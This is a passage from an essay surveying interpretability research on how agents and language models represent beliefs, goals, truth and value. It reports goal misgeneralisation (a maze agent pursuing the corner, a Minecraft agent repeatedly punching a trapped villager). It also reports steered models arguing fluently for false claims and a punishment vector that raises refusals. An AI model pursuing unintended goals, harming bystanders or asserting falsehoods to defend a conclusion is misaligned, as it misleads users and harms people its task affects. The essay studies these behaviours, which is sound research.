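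Engineers can instead train a world model to predict what the agent will observe. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two such models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. Simple probes could read the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, and the ball's position less accurately. Shifting IRIS's activations along the probes' directions also changed its predictions. Such a model gives engineers more to reuse when the goal changes, but it uses capacity on details that may never matter.

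### What many goals reveal about the world

An agent may need accurate information about the world even if nobody gives it a transition model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can pursue many goals. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent's policy maps the history so far and a goal to an action.

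A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one room and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − *δ* times the highest possible probability. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a robot will push a stiff door ten times and can succeed either by opening it at most *r* times or by opening it more than *r* times. The robot always chooses the likelier option, and its actions show which one it is pursuing. If each push has a 0.3 probability of opening the door, the robot will choose "more than two" over "at most two", but "at most three" over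 "more than three". An observer can infer from the switch at three that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35, and more pushes would narrow this range.

For a transition with true probability *P*, the theorem guarantees an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

If *P* is 0.25, *δ* is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the estimate will be within about 0.065 of the true value. If *n* is increased to 1,001, it will be within about 0.02. The agent may still know little about very rare events, because even a small error can be large compared with their probability.

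The theorem does not cover agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent always acts perfectly. However, their method worked in a small simulated environment with agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity (2026)* extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment and reduces the range of goals an agent must be able to achieve.

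The result from Richens and colleagues doesn't solve the problem of Ruth and Helen, whose different beliefs and desires produced the same choices, because it takes the agent's goals as given. A planner uses a world and a goal to find a policy. An observer who knows the policy and the world can try to infer the goal. Here the observer knows the policy and the goals, assumes that the agent is good at achieving them, and infers the world.

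The theorem assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it receives, so it doesn't show why the agent does so or whether it also wants something else. It also doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could work out the transition probabilities from the table, but no single entry would contain them, and changing one fact might require rewriting millions of entries.

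### One objective for everything

A chatbot also receives goals as inputs, in the form of instructions, but the theorem as stated doesn't apply to it because its environment is neither finite nor unchanging. Its design also doesn't reserve separate places for facts and goals, since pretraining has a single objective, predicting the next token.

Suppose a story describes a hungry traveller at a fork, with a bakery to the left and a well to the right. The next word after "She turned" is probably "left". That word's probability depends on both the town's layout and the traveller's hunger, so it resembles a Q-value, which combines facts and aims in one number.

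The training text also contains thirsty travellers at similar forks and hungry ones in other towns. A network that represented layouts and desires separately could reuse each in many stories, while memorising every combination would take far more capacity. This variety may push training towards separate representations, much as a wider range of goals pushes a value-equivalent model towards accuracy. But the pressure is indirect, and it would primarily separate the beliefs and desires of the people in the text.

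## Have goals been found as separate parts inside trained agents?

Many game-playing networks learn only which action to take, so their designers don't build in a separate part for goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one such network. It has 3.5 million weights, takes a picture of a maze as input, and selects whether to move up, down, left or right, or stay still. Another team had trained it with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the training mazes.

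When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. During training, an agent seeking cheese and an agent seeking the top right would have shown much the same behaviour and earned much the same reward, so the training did little to favour the intended goal. The range of training mazes also mattered, since related networks trained with cheese only in the corner square, or only in a two-by-two block, never pursued it outside the top-right region.

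Mini and colleagues tried to predict where the network would go in about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which improved the prediction even after accounting for the number of steps. Since the network has to walk around the walls, an efficient planner would use only the number of steps. The cheese therefore seems to attract the network more when the straight-line distance is short. One could describe the network as having two desires whose strength depends on the circumstances, or as following a single untidy rule, and its choices alone don't settle which description is better.

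### Moving the cheese inside the network

Like most networks that process images, this one arranges its activations in grids called channels, whose squares correspond roughly to places in the picture. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels by eye and found 11 that were active wherever the cheese was.

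To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers ran it on one maze while replacing the activations in all 11 with those from another maze. They repeated this for 200 mazes and checked the most likely action at the square where the two routes separate. This action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network mainly through the position of the cheese, though other features of the maze have some influence. The difference was much smaller when the researchers averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Activations from mazes with the cheese in a random place changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place.

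They then set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value. The network often moved to the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability of each correct step towards the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The network was harder to steer towards squares far from the route to the top right.

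### A desire for cheese or a belief about it?

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal. But if a channel is normally active where the cheese is, activating it somewhere else may simply make the network represent cheese there, without changing its desire for cheese. The swapped activations support this reading. The network went to the represented cheese when the activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, but not when they came from a maze with cheese far from that corner. It often does not go to real cheese in such places either.

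Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the network moved made it much less likely to go to the cheese. In most of the examples they show, it behaved as it did when the cheese was hidden. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. An agent that had lost its desire for cheese would ignore it everywhere, so the edit probably removed the information that there was cheese in that place.

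The best candidate for a change of desire is the "top-right vector" found by Mini and colleagues. They altered a maze so that a path led to the extreme top-right corner, and subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this difference to the activations made the network more likely to go to the corner, often in other mazes as well. Mini and colleagues suggest that the vector raises the priority of getting there. However, the two mazes also differ in whether the corner can be reached, so the vector may carry something like the belief that there is a way through. Subtracting the vector did not make the network avoid the corner, although one might expect it to if the vector measured how much the network wanted to be there.

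Smith's test about perception is hard to apply to this network. A belief that there is cheese on a square should fade when the agent arrives and sees none, but the network has no memory and calculates its activations from the current picture alone. The researchers also repeat their edit at every step, so the edited activation cannot fade.

A better experiment would change the desire by some other means. Researchers could train a copy of the network to avoid cheese, check that the same channels still track the cheese, and repeat the edit. The copy should move away from the edited square if the activation represents where the cheese is, but still move towards it if the activation represents where to go.

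Without such an experiment, the network passes only half of the intervention test. Researchers can apparently change where it represents the cheese as being without changing how it responds to cheese, but they have not shown that they can do the reverse. Its tendency to move towards cheese may lie in the weights of later layers, which turn information about the cheese's location into movements towards it.

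### A false belief that looks like a bad goal

The same ambiguity can affect a diagnosis of goal misgeneralisation. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied VPT, an agent with 250 million weights that plays the building game Minecraft. VPT first learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then from rewards for making a diamond pickaxe. It normally starts a game by walking to the nearest tree and hitting it to collect wood.

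Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and held him still with invisible barriers. In roughly 30% of games, the agent punched him to death, which took about 20 punches. They call this goal misgeneralisation, but they also say the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk. If so, the agent had the goal its designers intended, collecting wood, and the error was in its belief. The agent lost interest in villagers who were free to run away, which also suggests that it had no particular wish to hurt them.

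The two failures need different remedies. If the agent only wants wood, training it to recognise villagers should protect them. Better recognition of cheese would probably help the maze network less, because it sometimes went to the corner even though its channels could track the cheese anywhere in the maze.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

An agent that plans ahead should have more internal structure to find. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push boxes onto marked targets and cannot pull them, so a careless move can make a level impossible to finish. Several teams have studied agents that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, which does not require a model of how each move changes the game. These agents' networks carry activations over from one move to the next. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues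 found that one of these networks contained a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, from which direction (if any) the agent would next step onto it and in which direction (if any) it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the picture of the board, so they were not just computing the solution from the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it wait before moving.

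To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the range across the network's three layers.

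| What the edit redirected | Success with the probe's vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In these successful cases the boxes still ended up on their targets, so the edits changed how the agent pursued its final goal but not the goal itself. They don't show that editing can change a basic desire separately from beliefs.

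It is also unclear whether a plan of this kind is a belief or a desire. An arrow on a square represents the direction a box will move, and it also guides the agent's moves, which helps make that prediction true. If a wall blocks the box, the arrow can change to reflect that. This is close to what Millikan meant by a representation that both describes and directs.

### Preferences built into the way a plan grows

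To study how such plans form, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network with 96 channels in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Many single channels stood for movement in one direction. For example, if a "right" channel is active on a square, a box on that square will be pushed right. They identified 59 channels that held parts of the plan. Clearing what these channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the rate at which the agent solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

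The network extends its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. Some kernels take an active "right" square and activate the next square to the right. They therefore contain information about what a push does, which is part of a transition model, though training did not require one. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and remove it so another can replace it. If two routes remain, the more active one suppresses the other.

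Taufeeque and colleagues also compare these activations to Q-values, since the activations help decide between actions. In training, the agent lost 0.1 units of reward with every step, so a route that was ten steps longer should have been worth one unit less. Unlike Q-values, the activations don't reflect this difference. The agent still tends to choose shorter routes, because its kernels extend every route by only a few squares at a time and a short one usually connects a box to a target first. It also tends to keep going straight, because the kernels that extend a line have larger weights than those that turn a corner.

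The agent's preference for short routes is in the same kernels that hold its information about how boxes move, which is some of the clearest evidence of entanglement in a trained agent. Removing the preference would require changing the kernels without damaging this information, which may still be possible. Taufeeque and colleagues used their account of the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by making the kernels 1.4 times stronger, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

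None of the channels that the researchers could label represents the goal of getting boxes onto targets. Some channels record where the targets are, which is more like a belief, and the weights then start routes from those squares. If this agent has a basic desire, it probably consists in how the network responds to targets. That would fit Chalmers's expectation that standing desires are in a network's weights. However, the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels, so one of these may have a role that they missed.

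### Goals that belong to someone else

A network can also represent goals without having them. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained on recordings of agents that had to visit coloured places in a certain order. Some agents moved around a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. The recordings contained no rewards and no information about which colour an agent was heading for. The networks were trained only to predict what came next, much as a language model is.

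In the grid world, a probe could still decode an agent's current subgoal from the network's activations. The probe gave the right subgoal a higher probability as the network processed more of the agent's movements. Kobayashi and colleagues call this a belief about the agent's goals, and it does respond to evidence as a belief should.

They then let the networks choose the actions. For each subgoal, they trained a controller, a set of weights that altered the activations at one layer:

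*e* ← *e* + *Ue*

Here *e* is the list of activations and *U* is a table of numbers specific to one subgoal, such as going to the blue square. The network's own weights did not change. The researchers switched the controllers on in the right order to get the networks to complete longer sequences than any in the recordings, in new orders, with a high success rate.

The network's representation of another agent's desire seems able to serve as its own desire too, much as Millikan's grocery list has two uses. But the comparison may not be exact, because Kobayashi and colleagues trained the controllers on further recordings with the subgoals labelled, and the controllers might not work through the states that the probe reads. A probe could find the subgoal anywhere from the middle of the network to the end, whereas controllers worked best near the middle. In the last layers, the subgoal is still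 readable, but the network may already have mostly turned it into an action.

This intervention comes closer to changing a desire than anything in the maze study. A different controller sends the network to a different colour, and the network can still find its way around walls. The result shows that a network's knowledge of movement can serve different ends, but not that the network had a separate goal of its own before the researchers added the controllers.

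Training the parts together made them harder to separate. In another experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network that had to discover the controllers without labels. When they kept the original network's weights fixed, the second network learned to switch controllers almost exactly when the agent's subgoal changed. When they trained both networks together, it usually switched only once, at the very beginning. Most networks learn their knowledge and goals together, so this result is a reason not to expect the two to be neatly divided by default.

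### A language model's map of its surroundings

Language models are much larger than these networks, and their goals often come from the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid written as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and a goal. They instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step the model reasoned in writing and then chose one of four moves.

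In grids where a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. The model may have wanted the key for its own sake, or it may have believed the key might help.

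Researchers trained probes on the model's activations just before it began reasoning, to find out what it took its surroundings to be. The probes reconstructed a rough map with about 70% of squares correct. Their top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

Researchers can use the map to check whether a bad move came from an inaccurate belief. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right if the map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

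This is a good way to use evidence from inside an agent, but the probe's map is probably not quite what the model believed. If it were, the model's moves should have fitted the map better than the real grid, but they fitted the real grid slightly better. Moves that were wrong on the map were usually right on the real grid (61% to 87% of the time, depending on grid size), so the model must often have had better information than the probe recovered. Some of the agreement with the map is also probably accidental, because two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid.

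The researchers also tried changing the model's representation of the grid. They ran the model on two versions of a grid, with the agent or the goal in different places, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always did. But replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid.

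Even the successful edits address only one side of the intervention test. The researchers changed the location of the goal square but not the model's instruction to reach it.

### Belief, preference and decision

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, went further and tried to estimate beliefs and desires separately. They put the same language model in a grid with a key and a locked door, and analysed 3,194 of its decisions. They divide an agent into three parts: its beliefs about the current state, its preferences among possible states, and a decision mechanism that turns these into an action. In the formula for expected utility, the decision mechanism picks the action with the highest value, but a real agent may not follow that rule.

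Probes estimated the agent's beliefs about its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Together, they gave a probability to every possible state. The estimate of its preferences came from inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the values that would best explain an agent's choices. It gave each state *s* a value *g*(*s*), based on the model's activations in that state, and assumed that the agent tends to choose moves that lead to states with higher values.

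The belief–action gap is then the amount of expected value the agent gives up by its choice:

gap = max E[*g*(state after *a*′)] − E[*g*(state after *a*)]

where *a* is the action it took, the maximum is over all actions *a*′, and the expectations use the probabilities from the probes.

Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is on one square and a 30% chance that it is on another. Going up leads to a state worth 2 from the first square and 0 from the second, while going left leads to a state worth 1 from either. Going up is worth 1.4 on average, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.4. An agent that knew where it was would go up from the first square and left from the second, for an average of 1.7, so knowing the true state is worth 1.7 minus 1.4, or 0.3.

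Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities twice, once by making the model answer before it had reasoned and once after it had reasoned normally.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe finds the agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs and preferences better, even though its position had become harder to read. Its improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from a more accurate representation of its position. Arghal and colleagues had similarly found that their map became less accurate after reasoning, while the model's next move became easier to predict.

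The estimate of preferences is the weak point. On states left out of the fitting, the values predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall in the gap may come from a change in the fitted values, although the gap did fall under several settings of the method. There is little reason to identify a set of values with what an agent wants if those values fail to predict most of its choices.

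The poor predictions are not due to a lack of information in the activations. In a separate test with four rooms, the method predicted 45.4% of the model's own actions, but when the researchers fitted it to the best possible actions instead, it predicted 96.0% of those. The model seems to have had the information it needed to rank its moves well and often not to have acted on that ranking. In three cases it walked into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. (Asking may have brought out information that the model had not used when it chose.)

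Changes in the model's preferred move also rarely coincided with changes in its reported beliefs. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In the cases where they also asked about its surroundings, its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of these. It typically settled on its final choice about halfway through its reasoning.

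They then tried to change the model's choice. When they gave it reasoning copied from a different decision, it usually chose the move that this reasoning had led to. Adding one sentence that named its second choice as the correct move often made it switch, even when it had been fairly confident. Editing the activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal length. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning at a single layer produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases.

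Language models may be harder to steer in this way than the maze network because the same information is available in many layers and at many points in the text. A model can also attend again to the grid in its prompt. The failed edits therefore do not show that the model's beliefs and desires are inseparable, or that it did not use the activations the researchers changed. The edits also targeted the choice of a move, which depends on both beliefs and desires, rather than a belief or a desire itself.

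A more direct test would keep the grid the same and change only what the model is asked to reach. Researchers could run the model once with instructions to reach the goal square and once with instructions to reach the key, then copy activations from the second run into the first. If the model went to the key while probes still recovered the same map, the copied activations would have changed its goal without changing its representation of the grid.

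## Do language models represent the true and the good together?

If a language model used a single direction in its activations for both truth and goodness, a researcher could not make it rate something as better without also making it rate that thing as truer. The model would then fail the intervention test. But judging something good is different from wanting it, as Smith's example of depression was meant to show. Most experiments on goodness in language models study judgements, and only a few come close to studying desires.

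### Directions for truth

Researchers first looked for truth on its own. According to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labelling any statements as true or false, by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Marks and Tegmark then found directions that separated true statements from false ones across topics.

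These probes might have responded to wording instead of truth, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with classifiers that had access only to the words. One such classifier, trained on statements about cities and their negations, was right about half of the negated statements about Spanish translations, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes were right 96% and 99% of the time in two models. Other probes did badly. In the smaller model, a probe trained on statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" correctly classified only 7% of statements of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*". It had probably learned to detect whether *x* exceeded *y*, which makes statements in the first set true and those in the second false.

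Negation causes a similar problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified them as true or false almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers handled both affirmative and negated statements well. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted to statements and their negations together ranked a random true statement above a random false one between 94% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

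A truth direction that works in some situations may fail in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, failed on other kinds of true and false statements. Training on all the kinds at once produced directions that worked for all of them.

Another difficulty matters more for comparing truth with goodness. An accurate model agrees with true statements and rejects false ones, so a direction that separates the two groups might represent either truth or the model's agreement.

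### An axis for the true and the good

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, concluded that the true and the good do share a direction. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. Using 134 statements on which its answers were roughly balanced, they calculated the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most. In layer 28 it accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and the statements' readings on it correlated with the model's decisions at 0.892. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.)

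Lu and colleagues then asked the model about simple facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b" in the alphabet, and found the first principal component for this task too. The letter statements' readings on this truth axis correlated at 0.995 with their readings on the axis from the value statements. A similar comparison with an axis for positive and negative words gave a correlation of 0.964. They named their discovery the valence–assent axis, where valence means goodness or badness and assent means agreement.

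Steering along the axis changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, and it could make the model reject true claims or accept false ones. The model also wrote reasons supporting the steered answers. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, it asserted that *i* comes before *h*. On a question about frogs and toads, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". Lu and colleagues found that steering against the truth led to more false but coherent arguments in all eight models they tested.

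### How two clusters produce a correlation of 0.995

If the statements fall into two tight clusters, almost any two directions that separate the clusters will give readings with a correlation close to 1. The two axes could therefore point in quite different directions even though their readings have a correlation of 0.995.

Consider a space with only two dimensions. Let the truth direction be *t* = (1, 0) and the goodness direction be *g* = (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6. Suppose the statements that the model is about to call right lie around the point (5, 0) and those it is about to call wrong lie around (−5, 0), with a random scatter of standard deviation 0.5 in each dimension. Readings on *t* are then close to 5 or −5, and readings on *g* are close to 3 or −3. Their correlation is

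(25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6) / √(25.25 × 9.25) ≈ 0.99

where the terms with 25 come from the distance between the clusters and the smaller ones from the scatter. Within either cluster, the correlation is only 0.6. The overall figure is so high because both readings mostly depend on which cluster a statement belongs to. Similarly, in a room full of toddlers and mathematicians, height would correlate very closely with knowledge of calculus.

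Lu and colleagues also compared the axes directly. Their supplement reports that the truth axis has a similarity of 0.640 with the axis from the value statements and 0.556 with the axis from positive and negative words. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the axes do overlap, but they are far from identical. If we treat 0.64 as a cosine, a researcher who wanted to move the reading on one axis by 2 without changing the other would need a step of length 2.6 instead of 2.

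### Agreement or goodness?

In the supplement, Lu and colleagues also tested what the axis represents. For each model, they checked how well a letter statement's reading predicted the model's own answer and how well it predicted whether the statement was true. In the last two columns of the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Model | Correlation of readings | Similarity of axes | Predicts the model's answer | Predicts the truth |
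|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 |

In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's answers better than it predicted the truth. The clearest example is Gemma-2 9B, which got only 51% of the letter questions right, yet the axis predicted its answers perfectly. The exception is Qwen2.5 72B, whose axis separated true from false almost perfectly even though only 78% of its answers were right. Qwen's result is surprising if, as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* concludes, a model's activations mostly contain no more information than its answers do.

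The prompts support the same interpretation. In every task, the model had to choose between a positive and a negative verdict: support or oppose, positive or negative, right or wrong. Lu and colleagues measured the activations just before the answer, so the tasks may have shared an axis only because the model was about to give the same kind of answer in all of them.

Lu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. For headlines, the model answered with the letters M and N instead of A and B, so the axis isn't a preference for a particular letter. Steering also changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana", so it did not just push the model towards one of any two options. But "correct" is also a word for agreement, so this test can't distinguish agreement from goodness.

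Researchers could separate agreement from goodness by asking the model whether a headline is *negative*. For a headline about a plane crash, the right answer is "yes" even though the news is bad. The axis would represent agreement if the reading matched the "yes", and goodness if it matched the bad news.

Lu and colleagues partly accept the agreement reading. They suggest that the axis is a control signal for assent, and expect it to have little influence on a question like "3 + 8 = ?", which does not ask the model to accept or reject anything. They also compare their finding to the Socratic idea that virtue is knowledge, but they have not shown that the axis represents goodness, which the comparison requires.

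If the axis represents agreement, the false arguments are less surprising. Steering determines which side the model takes, and the model then argues for that side, as a student in a debating competition might. This doesn't require any change in what it believes. Some of the steered answers contained correct facts followed by a conclusion that contradicted them, so the model still had the information. The experiment provides even less evidence about desire. A model that says it supports a policy has judged the policy favourably, but nobody has shown that it would act to bring the policy about.

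### When moral judgements distort factual ones

There is better evidence that judgements of goodness affect judgements of fact. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences describing actions that ranged from admirable to terrible. They made four versions of each, with different numbers of grammatical errors, for a total of 68. In another 68 sentences, they added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels, such as a watch worn by a nurse who is present when someone donates a kidney.

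People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two sets of ratings. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which people scored 8.22. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water. As Cho and colleagues quote it, this sentence contains a small mistake, and people gave that version 4.95.

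The effect on prices could be even larger. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the objects' worth correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action and at only about 0.3 with the real prices. Closed models, whose weights are not public, separated morality from grammar but not always from price.

| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with morality | Price ratings: with real prices | Price ratings: with morality |
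|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The influence went only one way. The models' moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly, and neither grammatical errors nor expensive watches affected those ratings much. So the models don't have a single notion of goodness, because then bad grammar would have made an action seem worse.

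Cho and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations of the open models. They found a direction for each kind of value by subtracting the average activations for bad examples from those for good ones. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions on the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. For morality and price, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one, a change of sign that a single scale of goodness would not produce.

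### Turning the moral direction around

Next, Cho and colleagues intervened on the moral direction while the models rated grammar and price. Ordinary ablation did not work reliably, so they used a double ablation, which replaces the activations *x* with

*x* − 2(*x*·*d*)*d*

where *d* is the moral direction. This doesn't set the reading on *d* to zero. It reverses it, so that a very moral sentence looks very immoral along that direction. In the middle layers, the intervention made Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings less accurate but improved its grammar ratings. For price, the correlation with the truth rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change.

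Reversing the moral reading helped, which suggests that the models hold moral information in several places. This might also explain why ordinary ablation did so little. Suppose a sentence has a moral score of *m*, and this direction adds 0.3*m* to its grammar rating. If that were the only moral influence on the rating, the reversal would change the error from 0.3*m* to −0.3*m*, which is no better. But if moral information elsewhere in the model added another 0.2*m*, the reversal would change the total error from 0.5*m* to −0.1*m*, which is smaller.

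A sentence's grammar and a watch's price are matters of fact, so moral judgement was distorting the models' beliefs, at least as they expressed them. These judgements are therefore entangled in normal use, but they are largely separable under the intervention test. The researchers could weaken the moral judgement while the others kept working and even improved.

Cho and colleagues found the same correlations in the activations of models that had only been pretrained. They suspect this is partly because ordinary language uses "good" for deeds, sentences and watches alike. Post-training may reinforce the overlap by rewarding all sorts of good answers together.

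None of this shows that the models want anything. Qwen2.5 7B may underrate the grammar of a cruel sentence without wanting to prevent cruelty.

### What a reward recruits

Reward seems a better place to look for desires, because it shapes what an agent pursues. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models to move through a maze described in text. Each square held one of three emoji, chosen to have no good or bad associations. One earned a reward, one brought a penalty, and crossing the third reduced the total reward very slightly. After training, the researchers averaged the activations on routes that ended at the rewarded emoji and subtracted the average for the other routes, which gave them a vector for that emoji. They computed a vector for the penalised emoji in the same way. The two vectors pointed in almost opposite directions.

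Steering with these vectors also affected tasks unrelated to mazes. The punishment vector made a model describe its state more negatively, refuse more requests, and doubt its answers. Sometimes the model fell into long loops of correcting itself. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The vectors also worked on copies of the models that had never been trained on the maze, and similar effects appeared in models that had only been pretrained. Han and colleagues conclude that the maze training used an axis that already existed. They call it a functional welfare axis and interpret it as the model's estimate of how successfully it is pursuing its goals.

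On this description, the axis represents a belief, because an estimate of how things are going should match how they are actually going and change with new information. The estimate concerns goals, but an agent's knowledge that it is failing is different from its desire to succeed. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, makes a similar point with a cool-headed chess player who tracks whether she is winning but feels little pleasure or displeasure about it. Williams is asking about pleasure and pain, which he distinguishes from both beliefs and desires.

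The axis may also have something in common with the one found by Lu and colleagues. Han and colleagues measured confidence by asking a model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". Answering "True" and complying with a request rather than refusing it are both forms of agreement, so an axis of agreement would affect both confidence and compliance. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models in the maze answered only with compass directions, so there were no "yes" or "no" answers for the vectors to encode.

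### The same outcome with a different history

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested what such a direction represents. In their maze, an unavoidable wind carried the agent to a square worth either 15 or −15 points. In some runs, a message announced the outcome three steps in advance. In others, the agent didn't learn the outcome until the wind blew. Li and colleagues then found the direction that best separated good outcomes from bad ones.

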